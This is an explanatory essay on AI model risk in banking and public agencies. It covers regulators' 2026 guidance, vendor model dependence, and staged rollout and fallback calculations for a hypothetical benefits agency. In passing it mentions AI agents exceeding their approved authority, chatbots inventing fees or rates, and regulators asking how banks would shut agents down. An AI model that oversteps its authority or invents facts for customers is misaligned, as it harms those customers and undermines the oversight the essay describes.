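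A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the bank's default model but not a language model that reads a borrower's business plan and recommends a loan. The agencies do not explain what a bank should do when a language model's score is an input to a conventional model. The guidance still covers much of what banks run. S&P Global's *AI and banking* reported in October 2025 that older forms of machine learning were still central to many financial companies' AI projects.

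The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to the excluded systems. That leaves each bank to work out the details. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The OCC went further on 4 November, when it published a framework for its examiners that focuses on those systems. The framework uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that it creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may sort each use into one of four tiers based on seven factors, including the consequences of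 a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how much the system does on its own.

The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC also treats a chatbot's invented fees or interest rates as a possible breach of consumer law, so a bank whose chatbot misinformed a customer, as Air Canada's did, could face action from its regulator as well as a claim from the customer.

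This approach sensibly ranks systems by their authority. The OCC notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that examiners may count any activity outside a system's approved purpose as a failure of control, even if the result looks reasonable. A bank that counted only bad results would miss cases where an agent exceeded its authority but happened to cause no harm.

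### When the bank rents the model

Banks used other companies' models long before language models existed, and the 2011 guidance already applied the same principles to vendor models. RiskSpan, which sells validation services, says in *Validating Vendor Models* that validators often can't interview the developers, read the code or see the data used to build the model. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold such information, and suggests that banks compare a model with others when they can't examine the theory behind it.

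A rented language model makes this harder in two ways. The validators can test its answers, but they can't explain why its design should produce good lending decisions. They also have less power to challenge it, because only the provider can retrain it. If they find a flaw, they can change the instructions or restrict the model's use, but they can't have the bank's developers correct it, as they could with the bank's own loan-default model.

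The provider may also replace the model before the bank knows whether its decisions were good. If the bank had used DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat to recommend loans and counted the defaults a year later, the alias would by then have pointed to a different model, and the defaults would have shown only how good the old model's recommendations were.

The bank could shorten the delay by running each new version on loans it made two years ago, whose outcomes it knows. These loans went only to applicants the bank accepted, so they can't show whether the new version would wrongly refuse people the bank also refused. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of borderline applicants and accept that some would default.

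According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or if updates, new instructions or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. The OCC also warns examiners about suppliers' systems whose capabilities change in ways the bank can't see. The OCC can't solve this problem by examining banks, because the providers hold the missing information. A large bank may be able to demand it by contract, but a small one probably can't.

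Under the 2026 guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share, which would include the risk from three inventory entries depending on one rented model.

### What supervisors asked about dependence

In 2026, supervisors worried about what would happen if a bank's own AI system made mistakes, exceeded its authority or became unavailable, and about whether criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack banks. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of 13 October carried in Khaleej Times, covers both worries. Reuters relied on six unnamed people, and the American agencies and the Bank of England declined to comment.

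The three American regulators asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace each decision, and how it would shut an agent down. They also asked about models developed in China. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do. Euro area supervisors asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One of Reuters' sources said some firms still had significant gaps.

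In a July 2026 statement reproduced by the Banque de France, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, warned that Europe is exposed to political decisions made elsewhere because the leading AI providers are concentrated outside the EU. Some European banks and regulators had already complained of limited access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Reuters.

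### What supervisors asked about attacks

Most of the official documents from that summer concern attacks. The ESRB raised its assessment of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It expected advanced models to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term, because these models find and exploit software flaws quickly.

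On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) sent the heads of the large banks it supervises a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asking each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plans were to cover faster software repairs, better detection of intruders, checks on suppliers, and tested ways to recover. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months. Buch, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, placed the main responsibility on banks' management bodies. Only a few lines of the letter concern the risks of a bank's own use of AI, so a bank could write a thorough plan and still know little about how its lending would continue without a rented AI model.

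The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, pointed out that faster repairs are also risky. As AI finds more flaws, banks have to change their software more often, and a badly managed change can disrupt services even without an attack. According to Reuters, British supervisors also encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems that are entirely separate from their main technology, although these are expensive.

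Preparations such as a list of suppliers can help a bank with both cyberattacks and the loss of a model, because the list shows which outside software an attacker might exploit and which models the bank relies on. But a separate recovery system that restores a clean copy of the bank's software would not restore a model that its provider had withdrawn. The restored software would still send loan applications to that model and get no response, so the bank would also need lending staff or a second, already tested model.

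## Setting how much to rely on a system

A bank that rents models for lending can work out how much harm a fault would do before anyone corrected it, and limit its reliance to keep that harm acceptable. It can do this without a trustworthy forecast of how next year's model will perform. If the bank kept enough lending staff to replace every model, it would save little by renting them, and if it kept none, it would have to stop lending whenever a model failed, so it has to choose something in between.

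### The harm done before a correction

Exposure is the harm that accumulates before an organisation corrects a fault:

E = N × Δe × m × T × h

N is the number of cases the system handles each day, Δe is the rise in its error rate, and m is the share of the added errors that reviewers miss. T is the number of days until the organisation corrects the fault, and h is the average harm per error.

Suppose a national benefits agency makes 2,000 decisions each working day. An update raises its system's error rate from 1% to 4%, which adds 60 wrong decisions a day. Caseworkers miss half of them, and the agency takes 20 working days to notice the problem and switch back. By then it has sent out 600 additional wrong decisions. If each costs a family $200 on average, families lose $120,000 in total. If the agency had used the new version for only 10% of cases, it would have sent out 60 additional wrong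 decisions.

Software companies already make this calculation. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on introducing new software gradually, gives the example of a release that fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of requests go to that release, the overall failure rate rises by 1 percentage point.

The agency has several ways to reduce its exposure, and each changes a different part of the formula.

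| Control | Part of the formula | Additional wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 600 |
| Give the new version 10% of cases | N | 60 |
| Reject any update that adds more than 1 point of error | Δe | At most 200 |
| Give reviewers more time, so they miss 20% of errors | m | 240 |
| Check more decisions and keep the old version ready, so correction takes 5 days | T | 150 |
| Keep paying claimants while they appeal | h | 600, but each does less harm |

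The controls can interfere with each other. Suppose the agency needs all 20 days to collect enough checked decisions to be sure that something is wrong. If it gives the new version 10% of cases and checks the same share of them as before, collecting that evidence will take 200 days, and the agency will again send out 600 wrong decisions. To benefit from giving the new version fewer cases, it has to concentrate its checks on that version. It also has to count the two versions' errors separately, because the overall error rate would rise only from 1% to 1.3%.

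A small fault can do more harm than a large one because it takes longer to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two samples, detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2.5% takes about 2.8 times as many checked decisions as detecting a rise from 1% to 4%. The agency would need about 57 days to detect the smaller rise, rather than 20, and would send out about 850 extra wrong decisions in that time, rather than 600.

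The agency doesn't know Δe in advance, but it can use the formula in reverse to work out how many cases to give the new version. Suppose it could easily find and correct 150 wrong decisions. It could give the new version 500 cases a day for a rise of 3 percentage points that takes 20 days to correct, but only about 350 for a rise of 1.5 points that takes 57 days, so it should start with 350. The agency also has to decide which rises are too small to act on, since it would need more than a year to detect a rise of half a point.

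### Harm that nobody can reverse

The average harm from a wrong decision doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose one wrong decision in 1,000 causes a family to lose its home, which the agency values at $200,000, and the others do no harm. The average is still $200 and the exposure is still $120,000, but with 600 wrong decisions there is a 45% chance that at least one family loses its home. Switching back to the old version on day 20 would prevent further errors, but it wouldn't return the home, and money saved elsewhere wouldn't help that family.

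*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) makes a similar argument about environmental and economic policy. Economists usually look for the policy with the best average result, but when a policy could drive a species extinct or cause an economic catastrophe, the paper recommends looking for one that controls the worst outcomes.

The agency therefore needs a separate limit for cases where an error could do irreversible harm. If 2% of its decisions could stop payments to a household with no other income, the agency could reserve those 40 cases a day for caseworkers. At 15 minutes each, they would take ten hours a day, which is less than two full-time caseworkers' work. The grid operator does something similar when it doesn't let its AI system operate the circuit breakers.

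The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions by AI agents. It also advises organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, applied this idea to its own IT support. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%,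 which include security changes.

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell whether the company set the right limits. Dayos counts requests for access to its systems as fully reversible because it can withdraw access later. This looks doubtful, since an intruder who had access for an hour could copy files, and Dayos could never get the copies back. An organisation should ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

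### Advancing and retreating in stages

The agency could first run the new version on every claim without acting on its answers, which *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) calls shadow deployment. It could then give the new version 10% of claims, then 30%, then all of them.

At each stage, caseworkers check 25 of the new version's decisions a day, chosen at random, for 20 days. The agency advances if they find no more than 10 errors in the 500, and goes back to the old version as soon as they find an eleventh. A version with a 1% error rate has almost a 99% chance of passing a stage, while one with a 4% error rate has about a 1% chance. The faulty version would usually fail around day 11. In the 10% stage, the agency would have sent out about 33 additional wrong decisions by then.

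A version with a 2.5% error rate is more likely to pass. It has about a 30% chance of passing the first stage and a 9% chance of passing the first two.

As with the regression set, the agency should fix these numbers in advance, or a manager who has already promised savings may find reasons to disregard the eleventh error. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model rule. A service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly may fail 1,000 times in a million. If it exceeds that allowance over four weeks, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation.

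An organisation can rely less on a system without switching it off. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes named states between "deployable" and "blocked", and systems can move between them in either direction. A version restricted to some kinds of claim could regain the others once the problem is fixed.

The agency should run the old and new versions on the same days and randomly assign each claim to one of them. Google warns against comparing results before and after a full switch, because the work may have changed. For instance, the new version might look worse only because a factory closed the week before it started.

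The agency should also test whether it can scale back its use of the system when something goes wrong. arc42's *canary deployment*, a guide for software designers, suggests deliberately releasing a version with a 5% error rate to see whether the safeguards stop it at the first step. The agency could run this test on old claims so that no family receives a wrong decision.

GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced AI coding assistants in stages from October 2025. IMDA reports that GovTech began with its own employees, on lower-risk systems, and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and tested a controlled way to connect to tools. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. IMDA's account doesn't mention an error rate that GovTech had to meet before expanding, so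 an outsider can't tell what would have made it stop.

### Plans for slower, steady or faster progress

An agency deciding how many caseworkers to employ has to plan for years ahead, when the AI systems and the demand for benefits may be very different. Climate researchers have a similar problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the numbers to put into it. Robust decision-making means looking for a plan that gives acceptable results under many assumptions, without assigning a probability to each.

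Governments have started to prepare such assumptions for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but doesn't estimate how likely each is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

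Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, turns this approach into a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies. The framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues at its current pace or speeds up. A public body would monitor what AI systems can do, and classify each use by the type of risk, the sector and whether errors are reversible. It would use several safeguards together, redesign the work around the system, and review its arrangements every three or six months. It would also set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that a certain kind of incident might, for example, automatically lead to an independent review.

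Xavier criticises both waiting for certainty and rushing ahead under political pressure. But all the triggers he describes tighten control, so a public body that followed them literally would have no rules for relying more on AI. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds. It is a proposal based on existing reports and research, and Xavier acknowledges he did not test it.

The benefits agency can apply the idea to its staffing. Suppose a caseworker can decide 28 claims a day. If AI progress slows, the system can decide only the simplest 1,000 of the 2,000 daily claims well enough. If progress continues, it can decide 1,400. If progress speeds up, it can decide 2,700, but layoffs raise the number of daily claims to 3,000. The Government Office for Science expects widespread job losses in its fastest scenario. The table shows how many claims each plan would leave undecided every day. Its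 last column assumes that the agency loses the model altogether and 2,000 claims a day still arrive.

| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress speeds up | Model unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 caseworkers, no AI | 0 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 36 caseworkers with AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 992 |
| 8 caseworkers with AI | 776 | 376 | 76 | 1,776 |

The middle plan fails only if the agency loses the model. The agency could reduce that problem by training 20 people in other jobs to return to claims in an emergency. The number of claims left undecided each day would fall from 992 to 432, and after 20 working days the agency would be about four days behind. The agency can see that this is a good plan without deciding which future is most likely.

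This method still requires some judgment about probability. For any plan, it is possible to imagine a future that defeats it, such as one where the agency loses its model, its offices and half its staff in the same week. The agency therefore has to decide which futures are worth preparing for, and that depends partly on how likely they seem.

### When caution does more harm

Restricting an AI system can leave people relying on a worse alternative. Suppose the agency's caseworkers get 6% of decisions wrong without AI, and the system gets 4% wrong after the bad update. If the agency can't restore the old version and gives all 2,000 daily decisions to caseworkers, they will make 40 more mistakes a day than the faulty system would have. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the agency should keep using the system while it looks for a repair. But if the system's mistakes cost families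 $400 each and the caseworkers' cost $100, the caseworkers do less harm despite making more mistakes. The agency can find out which does less harm only by checking both sets of decisions in the same way.

Expanding slowly leads to more mistakes when an update is good. Suppose a new version reduces the error rate from 4% to 1%, and reviewers again miss half the errors. If the agency gives it only 10% of cases for 20 days, it will send out 540 wrong decisions that the new version would have prevented. Starting with 10% prevented the same number of wrong decisions in the earlier example. So if every update is like one of these two, starting small reduces mistakes on average only when a bad update is more likely than a good one.

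This is a serious objection to applying the same slow schedule to every update. An agency with good reason to expect an improvement, such as strong results on its regression set, can start with a larger share. It can also check decisions faster. If caseworkers checked 100 a day instead of 25, the stage would take five days instead of 20, and both a bad update and an unnecessary delay would do a quarter as much harm. The agency would need about four caseworkers for that week. The separate limit on irreversible decisions would stay in place.

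Avoiding updates only postpones the risk. Google Cloud (2018) warned that when a team stops releasing changes while its developers keep working, the changes build up and later releases are likely to break. An agency that keeps one snapshot for two years may face a similar problem when the provider retires that snapshot, because the agency will have to move to a very different model by a fixed date.

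A fallback can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose the agency expects to lose its model for 20 working days once every ten years, and considers employing 20 more caseworkers only for such outages. At $50,000 each a year, they would cost $10 million over the decade. Together they could decide 560 claims a day during the outage, which would save families a total of about 118,000 days of waiting before the model returned, at about $85 per day saved. If they did other useful work and practised on claims for ten days a year, the cost would fall to about $3.40 per day saved. The first arrangement is probably too expensive, but the second looks worthwhile. An online retailer may need even less of a fallback, since it can leave yesterday's prices in place for a few hours.

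Better models may justify giving AI systems more authority. If a new model makes fewer mistakes on the agency's own claims, the agency can let it decide more of them. As safeguards improve, Dayos plans to reconsider whether its agent can handle some of the 10% of requests it now leaves to people. But the Government Office for Science expects more capable systems to be harder to evaluate, so the agency's own checks are a stronger reason to expand a system's authority than general improvements in AI.

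Reserving irreversible decisions for people can also cause irreversible harm. If caseworkers wrongly stop payments to 1 in 1,000 households with no other income, and a new model would do so in only 1 in 10,000 cases, more families will lose their homes if caseworkers keep making these decisions. The agency could test the model by having it judge the same 40 cases a day without acting on its answers. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error, or three years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. Showing that the model was better than the caseworkers would only require a rate below 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 cases without an error, or 15 weeks. If the model passed, the agency would have a good reason to let it approve continued payments on its own, and to require both the model and a caseworker to agree before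 stopping any.
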